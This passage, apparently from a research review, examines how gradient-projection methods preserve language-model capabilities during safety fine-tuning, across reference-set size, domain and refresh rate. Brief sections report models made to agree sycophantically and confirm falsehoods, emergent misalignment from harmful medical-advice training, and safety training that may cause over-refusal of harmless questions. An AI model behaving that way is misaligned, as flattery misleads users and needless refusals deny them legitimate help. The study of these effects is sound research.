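Fang and colleagues tested few enough reference examples to see the first signs of failure. They took two models that had learned mathematical reasoning through reinforcement learning, fine-tuned each separately on eight commonsense tasks, and measured how much reasoning accuracy remained. Ordinary LoRA, which doesn't protect existing capabilities, reduced average accuracy from 63.8% to 8.3% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 80.1% to 9.4% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

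With 64 or more reference examples, NB-LoRA kept average reasoning accuracy between 63.3% and 63.6% for the larger model and between 79.3% and 79.8% for the smaller one, with no trend. With 32 examples, the averages fell to 61.7% and 78.0%. The larger model's drop comes almost entirely from training on WinoGrande, which left reasoning accuracy at 49.2%. After the other seven tasks, accuracy averaged 63.5%, the same as with larger samples. The smaller model's decline is more convincing because reasoning accuracy was lower with 32 examples than with 64 after all eight tasks. However, those eight results may share a single unlucky sample, which only repeated draws of 32 examples could rule out.

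Every token in a worked answer supplies an input to each layer, so 32 answers of 300 tokens each would give 9,600 inputs. That is plenty for an attention layer with 2,048-dimensional inputs, but fewer than the 11,008 input dimensions of the down-projection, the widest type of layer that NB-LoRA adapts. More than a thousand directions there would count as free only because no token in the sample covered them. This could explain why protection starts to weaken at about 32 examples, but Fang and colleagues did not test the layers separately.

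### The subspace keeps moving after accuracy levels off

Fang and colleagues also compared the null spaces themselves. They treated the null space estimated from 4,096 examples as the reference and measured its similarity to estimates from smaller samples by

similarity = (1/√(k₁k₂)) Σ cos²θᵢ,

where k₁ and k₂ are the dimensions of the two null spaces and the θᵢ are the principal angles between them. Identical spaces score 1. For most layers, the similarity rose quickly and largely levelled off beyond 512 examples. The estimate was therefore still changing between 64 and 512 examples, while retained reasoning accuracy was already flat.

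This measure can overstate how similar two null spaces are, for two reasons. First, two unrelated random subspaces that each fill a fraction f of the input space score about f, not zero. The first attention layer of the 3-billion-parameter model leaves 1,378 of 2,048 directions free, so chance alone would give a score of 0.67. Second, the measure averages over directions, which can hide a large difference in one of them. In layer 30, which has 393 free directions, two null spaces that agree on 392 of them and are orthogonal in the last would score 0.997. If a rare skill depended on that last direction, the skill could be completely unprotected and the similarity curve would still look flat.

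In *Frozen Cores Need Task Signal* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2026), accuracy also levelled off before the subspace did. The method uses gradients from calibration examples to choose 16 input and 16 output directions for each weight matrix, freezes them, and trains only a 16 × 16 matrix that connects them. As the number of calibration examples rose from 64 to 512, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy stayed between 78.8% and 80.1% on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, and varied by 0.4 points on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. The chosen directions kept changing over this range. Their average principal-angle cosine with those chosen from 512 examples first exceeded 0.93 for both the input and output directions at 128 examples.

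Ye and colleagues suggest that several nearby subspaces contain similarly useful directions, so training can succeed in any of them. This reasoning applies only partly to protection. They train inside their subspace, so it needs to contain only enough good directions, whereas a protected subspace needs to contain all the directions that matter. A cosine of 0.93 corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees, and a gradient at that angle to the protected subspace would still have 37% of its length outside it.

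The weaker directions seem to need more data. When Ye and colleagues raised the number of directions from 16 to 64 but still used 128 to 256 calibration examples, SVAMP accuracy fell from 79.7% to 70.6%. They attribute this partly to poor estimates of the weakest directions, where the theory predicts the largest errors. The larger setting also had 16 times as many trainable parameters, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

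### Refreshing matters more than adding examples

OGPSA's protected subspace goes out of date as training proceeds, so Sun and colleagues also varied how often they recomputed it.

| Training | Refresh interval | SimpleQA | IFEval | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Every 2 steps | 3.49 | 59.89 | 80.59 |
| DPO | Every 5 steps | 3.35 | 63.40 | 72.64 |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 2.91 | 61.92 | 65.04 |
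| DPO | Never | 1.50 | 60.81 | 65.07 |
| Supervised | Every 5 steps | 3.68 | 61.92 | 89.76 |
| Supervised | Every 15 steps | 3.56 | 64.14 | 87.69 |
| Supervised | Every 30 steps | 3.61 | 63.03 | 87.43 |
| Supervised | Never | 1.02 | 58.04 | 89.04 |

Without refreshing, supervised training lost almost all the protection of SimpleQA, as DPO did. The SimpleQA score fell from 3.61 to 1.02, compared with 0.79 without any projection. IFEval also lost nearly all its protection. These drops are many times larger than any difference between the results with 50 and 200 examples.

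The fixed subspace hurt some results, but after DPO it gave the highest MMLU score of any refresh setting, 74.93, above the original model's 73.50.

Each refresh also draws a new batch, so a run that never refreshes uses fewer reference examples as well as older gradients. Staleness is the more likely cause of the fall, because one batch is on average no noisier than the next. To isolate its effect, the experiment would have to recompute the gradients of one fixed batch at each refresh. If staleness is the cause, a developer who can compute only a fixed number of reference gradients should spread them over many refreshes instead of averaging them all at the start.

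How often to refresh depends on the type of training. Refreshing every 30 steps was enough to maintain the SimpleQA score in supervised training, but in DPO the score fell somewhat even with a refresh every 10 steps. NSPO and NB-LoRA, which preserve layer outputs, need no refreshing.

### The price of protecting more

Niu and colleagues attribute the loss of safety they report to the smaller null space that a larger sample leaves for safety training. If the safety gradient in a layer with 2,048 input directions were spread evenly over all of them, protecting 1,000 directions would leave 51% of the first-order improvement in safety, and protecting 1,600 would leave 22%. The actual loss is probably larger, because harmful requests share many directions with ordinary text.

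The mechanism follows from the algebra, but the sample-size sweep is too noisy to show it. A second sweep, in which Niu and colleagues lowered the eigenvalue cut-off from 0.05 to 0.005 and then to 0.0005, fits the mechanism better. Each reduction protects more directions. Average attack success rose from 4.2% to 4.4% and then to 4.7%, while the average general score stayed at 59.1 and then rose to 59.3. Because NSPO adds up activations without dividing by the number of tokens, making the sample four times as large has roughly the same effect on existing directions as making the cut-off four times as low. A hundredfold change in the cut-off moved attack success by only half a percentage point, so a fourfold increase in the sample should move it by much less, unless the new examples add many new directions.

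In NB-LoRA's experiments, extra protection did not noticeably reduce accuracy on the new tasks. Fang and colleagues varied the share of spectral energy that the protected directions must cover. In the 3-billion-parameter model, average reasoning accuracy was 48.1% at a share of 75%, 62.3% at 80% and 63.4% at 99%. Accuracy on the new tasks stayed between 84.7% and 85.5% throughout. Some losses are not visible in the averages, such as the drop in reasoning accuracy to 53.7% after training on HellaSwag at 90% coverage.

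They also taught the same model the eight commonsense tasks and then tool use, recomputing the null space in between to protect the commonsense tasks too. After both rounds, about 25% of input directions in the attention layers remained free. Tool-use accuracy rose from 35% to 74% on a small test of 62 examples, and reasoning accuracy stayed near 64%. These models evidently had room to learn more, but the overlap with ordinary text may leave less room for safety training.

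OGPSA protects only two directions, so a larger sample should not make it restrict safety training more, and the results are consistent with this. After supervised training, the StrongReject score was three to five points lower with projection than without it at every sample size. After DPO, the score was seven to nine points higher with projection, which does not follow from the first-order argument.

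### Which abilities these samples protected

The sweeps suggest that fairly small reference sets are enough for the abilities they tested: a few dozen examples per domain for OGPSA, about 64 for NB-LoRA, and no more than 512 for NSPO. All the sweeps used Qwen2.5 models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. Larger models have wider layers, so they could need more examples to cover the directions in those layers.

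Most of the tests also covered material similar to the reference data. OGPSA's reference set includes factual questions, and SimpleQA tests factual recall. NSPO's reference set contains mathematics and code, and four of its seven general benchmarks test mathematics or code. NB-LoRA's sweep measured reasoning on the same benchmark that supplied its reference examples. MMLU and SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge in 285 disciplines, cover a wider range of subjects, and neither score changed by more than about 0.2 points across NSPO's sample sizes. But each score is an average over many subjects, so losing ability in a few specialities would barely lower it.

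All these abilities are common, so even a small sample contains many examples that use them. A skill that occurs once in 10,000 examples would probably be missing from the largest sample in any of the sweeps, and none of the benchmarks would reveal its loss. To find out whether sample size matters for such skills, a developer would have to choose some in advance, confirm that unprotected training damages them, and measure them separately as the reference set grows.

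The source of the examples may matter more than their number. When Ye and colleagues chose directions for SVAMP using examples from a sentiment-classification task, accuracy fell by 7.1 points. With examples of the right kind, accuracy varied by less than a fifth of that amount as the number rose from 64 to 512.

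## Experiments that vary the domain and test what was left out

A developer can test whether a reference set protects capabilities it does not sample by filling it with data from one domain and measuring abilities in another. In the results so far, some reference sets protected abilities far from their own subject, but at least one did little to protect the ability it seemed to match best.

### One reference domain at a time

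OGPSA normally protects two averaged gradients, one for helpfulness from UltraFeedback and one for truthfulness from HaluEval. Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with only one of these domains, and with both domains averaged into a single gradient. The original model scored 3.33 on SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 64.33 on IFEval (explicit instructions).

| Reference data | SimpleQA, DPO | IFEval, DPO | SimpleQA, supervised | IFEval, supervised |
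|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 1.57 | 63.22 | 0.79 | 57.30 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.94 | 62.48 | 1.16 | 58.04 |
| Truthfulness only | 3.17 | 61.74 | 3.70 | 62.85 |
| Both, averaged into one direction | 3.28 | 61.00 | 3.49 | 63.40 |
| Both, one direction each | 3.35 | 63.40 | 3.61 | 63.03 |

The model retained factual recall only when the reference set included truthfulness examples. After DPO, it answered 137 SimpleQA questions correctly with the truthfulness reference (HaluEval), 84 with the helpfulness reference and 68 without projection. The 16-answer gain from the helpfulness reference is small enough that it could be due to chance. These results are consistent with a reference set protecting mainly its own subject, since HaluEval and SimpleQA both concern facts.

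The IFEval scores do not fit that view. They fell most in supervised training, where the truthfulness reference saved 30 of the test's 541 prompts. The helpfulness reference, UltraFeedback, saved only 4, although it looks like the natural reference for instruction-following. A difference of 30 prompts is nearly twice the standard deviation expected from chance alone, so it is probably real.

Averaging may explain why UltraFeedback did so little. Its examples cover many topics and styles, and gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. The examples contain something useful for factual recall, because mixing 10,000 of them into supervised training brought SimpleQA back to 3.47, but one averaged gradient apparently failed to capture it.

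The ablation by Sun and colleagues does not establish that separate directions for the two domains protect more than a single averaged direction. After DPO, separate directions scored higher by 2.4 points on IFEval and 1.5 on HHH, a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers. After supervised training, the averaged direction scored higher on both, by 0.4 and 1.7 points. Sun and colleagues nevertheless conclude that separate directions give the best overall balance.

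### A reference set of school mathematics

In a more demanding test, Sun and colleagues replaced both domains with 200 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and repeated the supervised training. With one dataset, OGPSA protected only one direction at a time. AdvGLUE tests language understanding on sentences altered to mislead a model.

| Benchmark | Original model | No projection | Default reference | GSM8K only |
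|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 3.33 | 0.79 | 3.61 | 3.44 |
| IFEval | 64.33 | 57.30 | 63.03 | 60.63 |
| MMLU | 73.50 | 72.00 | 73.21 | 73.07 |
| AdvGLUE | 77.55 | 69.48 | 69.72 | 69.58 |
| StrongReject | 44.83 | 90.48 | 87.37 | 91.23 |

With the mathematics reference data, the model answered 149 SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 34 after plain supervised training and 144 before any safety training. School word problems do not ask for obscure facts, so the reference data did not sample factual recall, yet the model showed no loss of it.

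The other gains are less certain. The IFEval score recovered about half its loss, but that is only 18 prompts, roughly one standard deviation. Scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 8.82 to 10.98 on the 2024 problems and from 6.08 to 7.65 on the 2025 problems. All four scores are multiples of 1/510, which suggests 17 attempts at each of 30 problems, so the rises amount to 11 and 8 more correct answers. Scores can also differ by about a point for no clear reason. The GPQA score for plain supervised training is 34.18 in the main results and 33.00 in the GSM8K swap results.

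AdvGLUE is the counterexample, because it tests a kind of language understanding that the reference data neither sampled nor protected. Supervised training lowered the model's score by eight points, and neither reference set recovered more than a quarter of a point. The loss was avoidable, since mixing in UltraFeedback examples kept the score at 75.35.

The same reference set did protect AdvGLUE performance in another model, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. DPO lowered that model's score from 46.30 to 33.17, and OGPSA with the default reference brought it to 49.59. The abilities a reference set protects evidently also depend on the model and the kind of safety training.

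### Shared abilities or fewer refusals

A direction picked at random from billions would hardly overlap with the safety gradient, so removing it would change almost nothing. If projection caused the SimpleQA score to recover, the gradient from the mathematics problems must overlap strongly with the part of safety training that damaged factual recall. The StrongReject score was slightly higher with projection than without it, so projection did not simply weaken the safety training.

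This overlap has at least two possible explanations, and the experiment tests neither. One is that mathematics and factual recall use some of the same mechanisms in the model, so their gradients share directions. If so, a small reference set might protect many abilities that use those mechanisms.

The second explanation is that safety training made the model refuse too often. The safety data consist of refusals that GPT-4o-mini wrote for 10,000 prompts. Training on them could raise the probability of refusing any prompt, harmful or not, and a model that declines a SimpleQA question gets no credit even if it knows the answer. Ordinary reference examples contain answers, so their gradients oppose a general tendency to refuse. Projection would then remove that tendency and leave the part of the update specific to harmful requests. This would explain why factual recall recovered without any loss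 of safety.

Two results count against a simple version of the refusal explanation. The helpfulness reference barely helped SimpleQA, even though the answers in UltraFeedback are ordinary answers too. Length might be the reason, because a model usually starts to answer or refuse in its first few words, and those words make up less of the average loss in UltraFeedback's long examples than in short factual answers and short mathematics solutions. The AdvGLUE result is harder to explain, because its score did not recover and should have if refusals had caused the drop.

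The published safety scores cannot settle the matter. XSTest, one of the benchmarks, contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and so can reveal excessive refusal, but Sun and colleagues used only its unsafe prompts. Several inexpensive tests would help:

- SimpleQA's grading distinguishes wrong answers from questions the model did not attempt. A large rise in unattempted questions after plain safety training, which disappears with projection, would point to refusals.
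- The tester could write the first words of each answer and let the model finish it. If accuracy then returns without projection, the knowledge was intact all along.
- The developer could build a reference set from trivial exchanges, such as repeating a word or returning a greeting. If it protects SimpleQA as well as GSM8K does, mathematical content is irrelevant.

How far the result generalises depends on whether refusals were the problem. If they were, almost any short, ordinary answers could serve as reference data, and they would protect every ability against refusals. They might still not protect an ability that safety training damages in some other way.

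### NSPO with code, general text or mathematics

NSPO protects the input directions that reference text uses in each layer. Niu and colleagues compared projections from code, general instructions, mathematics and a mixture of the three, again using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last row averages the seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original model | Code | General | Mathematics | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
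| MMLU | 71.71 | 71.71 | 71.67 | 71.70 | 71.70 |
| SuperGPQA | 27.72 | 28.98 | 29.05 | 29.01 | 28.81 |
| AlpacaEval | 94.35 | 92.36 | 93.73 | 94.22 | 94.41 |
| GSM8K | 81.65 | 83.17 | 83.40 | 82.94 | 83.09 |
| MATH | 74.80 | 74.90 | 75.50 | 75.10 | 75.00 |
| OlympiadBench | 37.80 | 38.70 | 37.90 | 37.90 | 38.50 |
| LiveCodeBench | 24.07 | 24.37 | 24.05 | 24.45 | 23.88 |
| Average | 58.87 | 59.17 | 59.33 | 59.33 | 59.34 |

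Niu and colleagues conclude that the mixture preserves general ability best in both Qwen and Llama3-8B-Instruct. On Qwen, the mixture's average is 0.01 points above the averages for general text and for mathematics, a difference too small to show an advantage. On six of the seven benchmarks, the scores for all four reference sets were within a point of each other.

Matching the reference to the test did not help either. The mathematics reference gave the lowest of the four scores on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and slightly outscored the code reference on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The one larger gap was on AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended instructions. The code reference scored two points below the mixture there, but this could be noise. Each AlpacaEval score has a reported uncertainty of about 0.9 points, so the gap is only about one and a half times the uncertainty of a difference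 between two scores. A real loss would be plausible, since code is the source least like ordinary conversation.

The same reinforcement learning reduced general ability when it was run without projection or a penalty for drifting, so each single-domain reference apparently prevented losses in the other domains as well.

NSPO's low cut-off is a likely explanation, because a thousand programming examples also contain English descriptions, numbers and punctuation, and so may cover most of the directions that mathematics and conversation need. Measuring the overlap between the protected subspaces from the three sources would check this. A language in another script would be a harder test than any of these benchmarks.

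The choice of domain might also affect safety. The model gave harmful answers to 26.14% of SORRY-Bench requests when trained with the general reference data, compared with 21.82% with code. Ordinary prose probably shares more directions with harmful requests than code does, so protecting it could leave less room for safety training. However, the 4.3-point gap is no larger than the spread among NSPO's reported scores for what appears to be a single configuration.

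### NB-LoRA beyond its source benchmark

Fang and colleagues built NB-LoRA's constraint from one mathematics corpus, fine-tuned the model on a new task and tested it on four other benchmarks. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the corpus was MATH-lighteval, a set of competition problems. The scores match those they report after training on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. In the table, "replay" means plain LoRA with a few worked solutions mixed into the new training data.

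| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Plain LoRA | Replay | NB-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-lighteval (source) | 63.8% | 8.9% | 61.8% | 63.5% |
| MATH-500 | 62.4% | 5.2% | 62.6% | 62.2% |
| AGIEval mathematics | 62.0% | 5.1% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| GSM8K | 84.2% | 0.0% | 56.2% | 84.3% |
| MMLU-STEM | 65.9% | 42.0% | 47.6% | 63.6% |

Replay and NB-LoRA both kept most of the accuracy on competition mathematics, but replay lost 28 points on GSM8K's school problems, while NB-LoRA lost nothing there. Replay also lost most of what plain LoRA lost on MMLU-STEM, which covers science, engineering and mathematics. A model can therefore score well on the source benchmark despite large losses on related benchmarks, and NB-LoRA's constraint on layer outputs protected performance on those benchmarks much better than replay did.

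MMLU-STEM is the furthest of these tests from the reference corpus. NB-LoRA lost 2.3 points on it but still prevented about 90% of the loss under plain LoRA. Adam-NSCL also scored 63.6%. ARC-Challenge and MMLU-STEM both consist of multiple-choice science questions, so the new training could have altered the MMLU-STEM answers directly, and distance from mathematics may not be the cause of the loss. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a constraint from GSM8K, the MMLU-STEM score was 54.7% both before and after training.

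As with refusals, a shared failure may make the protection look broader than it is. A fall from 84.2% to exactly zero on school mathematics looks more like one change in behaviour than the loss of many separate skills. For example, the model may have started giving short answers in the format of the new task without working through the problem. If so, any constraint that preserved the habit of step-by-step reasoning would restore all the mathematics scores together. Sorting the wrong answers by whether they include worked steps would show how much of the loss this explains.

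The held-out benchmarks are also similar to the reference data. MATH-500 comes from the same collection of competition problems as MATH-lighteval, and all four benchmarks cover mathematics or science. The results support the claim that one mathematics corpus protects mathematical reasoning in general, but the benchmarks do not test writing, translation or factual knowledge outside the sciences.

### Calibration from the wrong domain

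Ye and colleagues provide the most direct measurements for mismatched reference data, though their method uses examples to choose the directions training may use rather than those it must avoid. Before choosing directions, they rescale the calibration gradient by the typical size of each input and each error, a step called Fisher whitening, so that directions are not chosen merely because their values are large. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on SVAMP's arithmetic problems, using directions from four sources.

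| Source of the directions | Accuracy on SVAMP | Loss from mismatch | Share of the advantage over random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP itself | 79.7% | – | 100% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.0% | 1.7 points | 80% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 74.6% | 5.1 points | 40% |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 72.6% | 7.1 points | 16% |

Directions from film reviews were hardly better than random ones, which gave 71.2%. The losses grow as the source becomes less like the target. Ye and colleagues add that more examples from the wrong domain cannot correct this, because they only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

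In OGPSA, by contrast, mathematics problems protected factual recall. The two methods use their directions for different purposes, which may explain the difference. Training on SVAMP requires directions that improve arithmetic, and film reviews provide few of them. To protect existing capabilities, OGPSA needs only the directions in which the safety gradient would do damage, and those may be few and shared by many abilities. The mismatch losses are therefore a reason for caution about transfer between domains, but not an estimate of how much capability would be lost with a mismatched reference set.

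*Fora* (2026) compares projections based on the geometry of a model's weights with projections based on how the model performs the capability. When a mathematics model learned translation, its retained GSM8K score was 1.79 points higher with the second kind. This modest gain suggests that evidence about the capability adds information that the weights alone do not provide.

### The reverse case: limited alignment data

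Sometimes the problem is reversed, and training for a new capability damages a model's alignment. The reference data must then represent good behaviour in general. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) tested seven methods on this problem, including gradient projection with alignment data as the reference set.

The first experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns bad behaviour in one area starts to behave badly in others. The aim was to confine the bad advice to medicine, using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers as alignment data. When these examples were simply mixed into the training data, the model fitted them, but its general alignment fell slightly. Giving the examples more weight improved general alignment, but the model then learned the medical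 task less well.

The two methods with the best trade-off were DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, and a penalty on any change in the model's output probabilities on the alignment data. A more diverse safety dataset worked better in the mixture than correct answers from a set of 221 examples.

The second experiment taught Gemma-2b-it to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, a user asked the model to confirm a proposed answer, which was always correct. The model learned to agree and afterwards also confirmed false statements about other mathematics, capital cities and medicine. The alignment data contained only corrections of false claims about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical skill and honest disagreement, though the error bars over six training runs were wide.

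Protection still depended on the subject of the alignment data. Only alignment data about greatest common divisors prevented the false confirmations on questions about them. Azarbal and colleagues report that distance in meaning between the alignment data and the test helped predict success. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) similarly found that the distance of a prompt's activations from the harmful training data strongly predicted how badly the model behaved.

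A toy experiment in *Selective Generalization* separates two kinds of distance. The model first learned to assign colours to points according to a trigger word from one of seven categories, such as animals, foods or random strings. Further training then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions, and accuracy on every other category fell to zero. The experimenters tried to prevent this loss by mixing in examples with triggers from one other category.

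- One trigger usually rescued only itself. Random strings were the exception, as a single string restored much of the accuracy on other strings.
- With five triggers from one category, accuracy also recovered in categories outside the added data, if that category was objects, foods, actions or animals.
- Words for negative emotions were the hardest to rescue. Adding them improved accuracy slowly within their own category and rarely helped the others.

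Negative emotions are the category closest in meaning to the words whose colours the training reversed, and random strings are the furthest. An ability therefore seems easier to protect when it is close to the reference data and far from the new training data. The first-order formula for projection has the same two parts, the residual and its overlap with the projected safety gradient.

This suggests that safety training most needs reference examples for the abilities closest to what the model is trained to refuse, such as answering harmless questions about medicine, chemistry or computer security. However, the experiments behind this inference mixed data instead of projecting gradients, and a tendency to agree or behave badly may spread differently from a skill.

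A few examples can be enough when the behaviour to preserve is narrower. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), 20 alignment examples kept a model's harmfulness score at 3.50 (lower is safer) while it learned a new task with 94.04% accuracy. The choice of loss made a large difference. With 10 examples, matching the original model's full output probabilities gave a score of 4.6, while training only on the text of the answers gave 31.5. OGPSA's reference losses use only the answers, so matching full probabilities might make the same small reference set more effective, though nobody appears to have tried this for safety training with projection.

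### Languages, tools and rare domains

None of these experiments leaves a second language, the use of software tools or a rare specialist field out of the reference set and then measures it after training with projection. We know of no other projection study from 2025 or 2026 that does. Fang and colleagues include tool use, but as a new task for the model to learn, so their tool-use score does not show whether projection protects an existing ability that the reference set omitted.

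The closest test across languages comes from quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits and uses a small calibration set to limit the damage. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) found that calibration data in several languages consistently worked better than English alone for Llama3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Calibration in one language also affected related languages, such as others in the Bantu family. Quantization's rounding errors differ from safety updates, but these results give some reason to doubt that an English reference set fully protects other languages.

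A developer can choose reference examples during training instead of fixing the domains in advance. *Two to Tango* (2026) describes a method that searches a larger pool for examples that the model currently preserves poorly and whose gradients conflict with the new task. The method is mainly used to protect safety during later fine-tuning, but it also accepts other kinds of reference data. Applied to safety training, it could add medical questions as soon as learning to refuse began to damage the model's answers to them. It would still miss any language or specialist skill absent from the pool.

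## Which abilities post-training erases, item by item

In the OGPSA experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 144 SimpleQA questions correctly before safety training and 145 after DPO with the default reference set. These could be nearly the same questions, or the model could have lost 60 correct answers and gained 61 others. Both would produce the same score. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as the fall in a model's mean score over a suite of benchmarks, so gains can offset losses both within a benchmark and between benchmarks.

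Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) give an example of the second kind in *CapTrack*. After they trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on legal data, its scores rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and by 0.7% on IFEval, but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%.

### Counting losses and gains separately

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answer to each question before and after a training stage. It measures forgetting, F, as the share of all questions that the model answered correctly before the stage and incorrectly after it. It counts changes from incorrect to correct separately, as gains. The change in average accuracy is gains minus F.

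Most of their tests are multiple-choice, so some changes are only lucky guesses that later fail. If a model guesses evenly among k options whenever it does not know the answer, it makes k − 1 errors for each lucky hit. A model with accuracy a therefore gets a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. Harmon and colleagues multiply this share by the error rate after training and subtract the product:

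corrected F = F − [(1 − a_before)/(k − 1)] · (1 − a_after),

with negative results set to zero. The correction for gains is the same.

Suppose a model scores 700 out of 1,000 on four-option questions both before and after training, but 100 answers change from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right. By the formula, 100 of the first 700 correct answers were lucky guesses, and 30% of those, or 30, should be wrong after training. That leaves 70 real losses and 70 real gains. The model knew 600 answers before training, so it lost about 12% of what it knew while its score stayed the same.

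The correction is probably too small. It treats a lucky guess before training and an error afterwards as independent, but both happen mainly on questions the model can't answer reliably. If the model answered the same 600 questions correctly throughout and chose at random each time on the other 400, then 400 × ¼ × ¾ = 75 answers would change in each direction by chance, but the formula subtracts only 30. Real models guess less randomly than this because they often repeat the same wrong answer. A safer baseline would be the number of answers that change between two runs of the original model.

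### What ordinary post-training loses

Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to almost 30 pairs of models on 12 public benchmarks covering nearly 100 subdomains. The table lists corrected losses and gains as percentages of all questions.

| Model and training stage | All: lost / gained | Mathematics: lost / gained | Culture: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning | 10.8 / 11.4 | 7.3 / 19.3 | 25.3 / 3.9 |
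| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction tuning | 6.7 / 8.2 | 4.5 / 15.9 | 15.2 / 3.0 |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B, reasoning training | 9.3 / 15.4 | 3.3 / 35.0 | 29.0 / 2.8 |
| s1.1 7B, reasoning training on little data | 7.7 / 9.1 | 6.6 / 11.5 | 12.1 / 5.7 |
| OpenMath2 8B, large-scale mathematics training | 28.8 / 4.2 | 17.1 / 6.9 | 49.9 / 0.5 |
| INTELLECT-2 32B, further reinforcement learning | 1.3 / 1.4 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 1.1 |

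Instruction tuning raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.6 points, but the model went from right to wrong on 10.8% of the questions, about a fifth of those it had answered correctly before. Some of this loss is noise. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training hardly changed INTELLECT-2, yet it still lost 1.3% of the questions, which gives a rough estimate of the noise. Noise is probably higher in smaller models, which have learned fewer of the answers.

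Noise cannot explain the pattern across subjects, since it should produce about as many gains as losses. Mathematics gained far more than it lost in most of these runs, and culture did the reverse. The culture category contains only two tests, one on whether statements about sport are plausible and one on film recommendations. Its losses show that training can badly damage a narrow ability while the average rises, but two tests are too few to show that cultural knowledge in general is fragile.

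Larger models usually lost less. After instruction tuning, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder lost 13.0% of the questions and the 32-billion-parameter version lost 8.4%. The study did not include safety training.

### Rare facts

Experiments that count lost facts do not show a simple link between a fact's rarity and its loss, but none of them used safety training. Rare facts may still suffer most from safety training, since the model saw them least often. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback particularly harms such knowledge, because reward models are trained mostly on common material and teach the model to hedge or refuse when a question is obscure.

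Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, found the opposite pattern. They built a graph of 432,562 verified facts and fine-tuned four Qwen and Gemma models (2 to 31 billion parameters) on false versions of a few of those facts, such as a new capital for France. They then tested each model on facts up to five links away that it had previously answered correctly. All four models got popular facts wrong more often than rare ones.

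Two features of the design limit what this implies about rare skills. First, popularity here means the number of facts in the graph that share the same answer, so an obscure footballer's birthplace counts as popular if it is London. Second, the comparison covers only facts the model already knew, and the few rare facts it knew may be ones it had learned unusually well.

The same work includes a test close to the question of reference sets. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's outputs on a small set of "anchor" facts with no connection in the graph to the updated ones. On Qwen3.5-9B, the average share of known facts that the model lost was:

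- 79.8% without anchors
- 74.7% with random anchors
- 71.6% with rare anchors
- 68.0% with popular anchors

Even five popular anchors reduced the damage, though most of it remained. A handful of facts can therefore protect others outside the set, and the choice of facts matters. In one of four further comparisons, random anchors raised losses from 9.3% to 35.1%. The method penalises changes in output rather than projecting gradients, so these figures do not carry over directly to OGPSA or NSPO.

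*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tracked how well a model recalled the identifiers of terms in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, while it was fine-tuned on some of those terms. The model lost known identifiers at a 90% lower rate for terms in the training set than for terms outside it. Neither a term's popularity nor a measure of the model's latent knowledge predicted which identifiers it would lose. If safety training behaves the same way, a developer could not use a fact's frequency to predict whether the model would forget it.

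A common design leaves out the facts that may be most at risk. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) fine-tunes models on unknown facts and measures how much they forget of a held-out set of known facts. That set contains only facts the model knows very well, so it excludes those the model recalls only on some attempts, which one might expect to include rare facts.

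### Languages outside the training data

The most direct evidence from safety training concerns languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, 2026) started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B whose refusal behaviour other developers had removed. They used DPO to teach the models to refuse again, with either 2,889 English examples or the same number in each of 12 European languages. They then measured what the models retained with Global MMLU, a translated knowledge test.

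| Languages tested | 8B: before | 8B: English data | 8B: 12 languages | 70B: before | 70B: English data | 70B: 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six high-resource languages | 56.56 | 56.60 | 56.28 | 76.37 | 76.21 | 76.20 |
| Polish, Czech, Lithuanian | 46.51 | 46.50 | 46.16 | 68.53 | 68.54 | 68.19 |
| Chinese and Korean (in neither dataset) | 48.50 | 48.43 | 48.13 | 69.44 | 69.41 | 69.16 |

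All the changes are below half a point, and languages absent from the data lost hardly more than those included. Training on twelve languages lowered scores slightly more than training on English, perhaps only because it used twelve times as many examples. Each figure is an average, so it could still hide thousands of gains and losses that cancel out. The losses may also be smaller than they would be for models learning to refuse for the first time, since these models had already been through safety training once.

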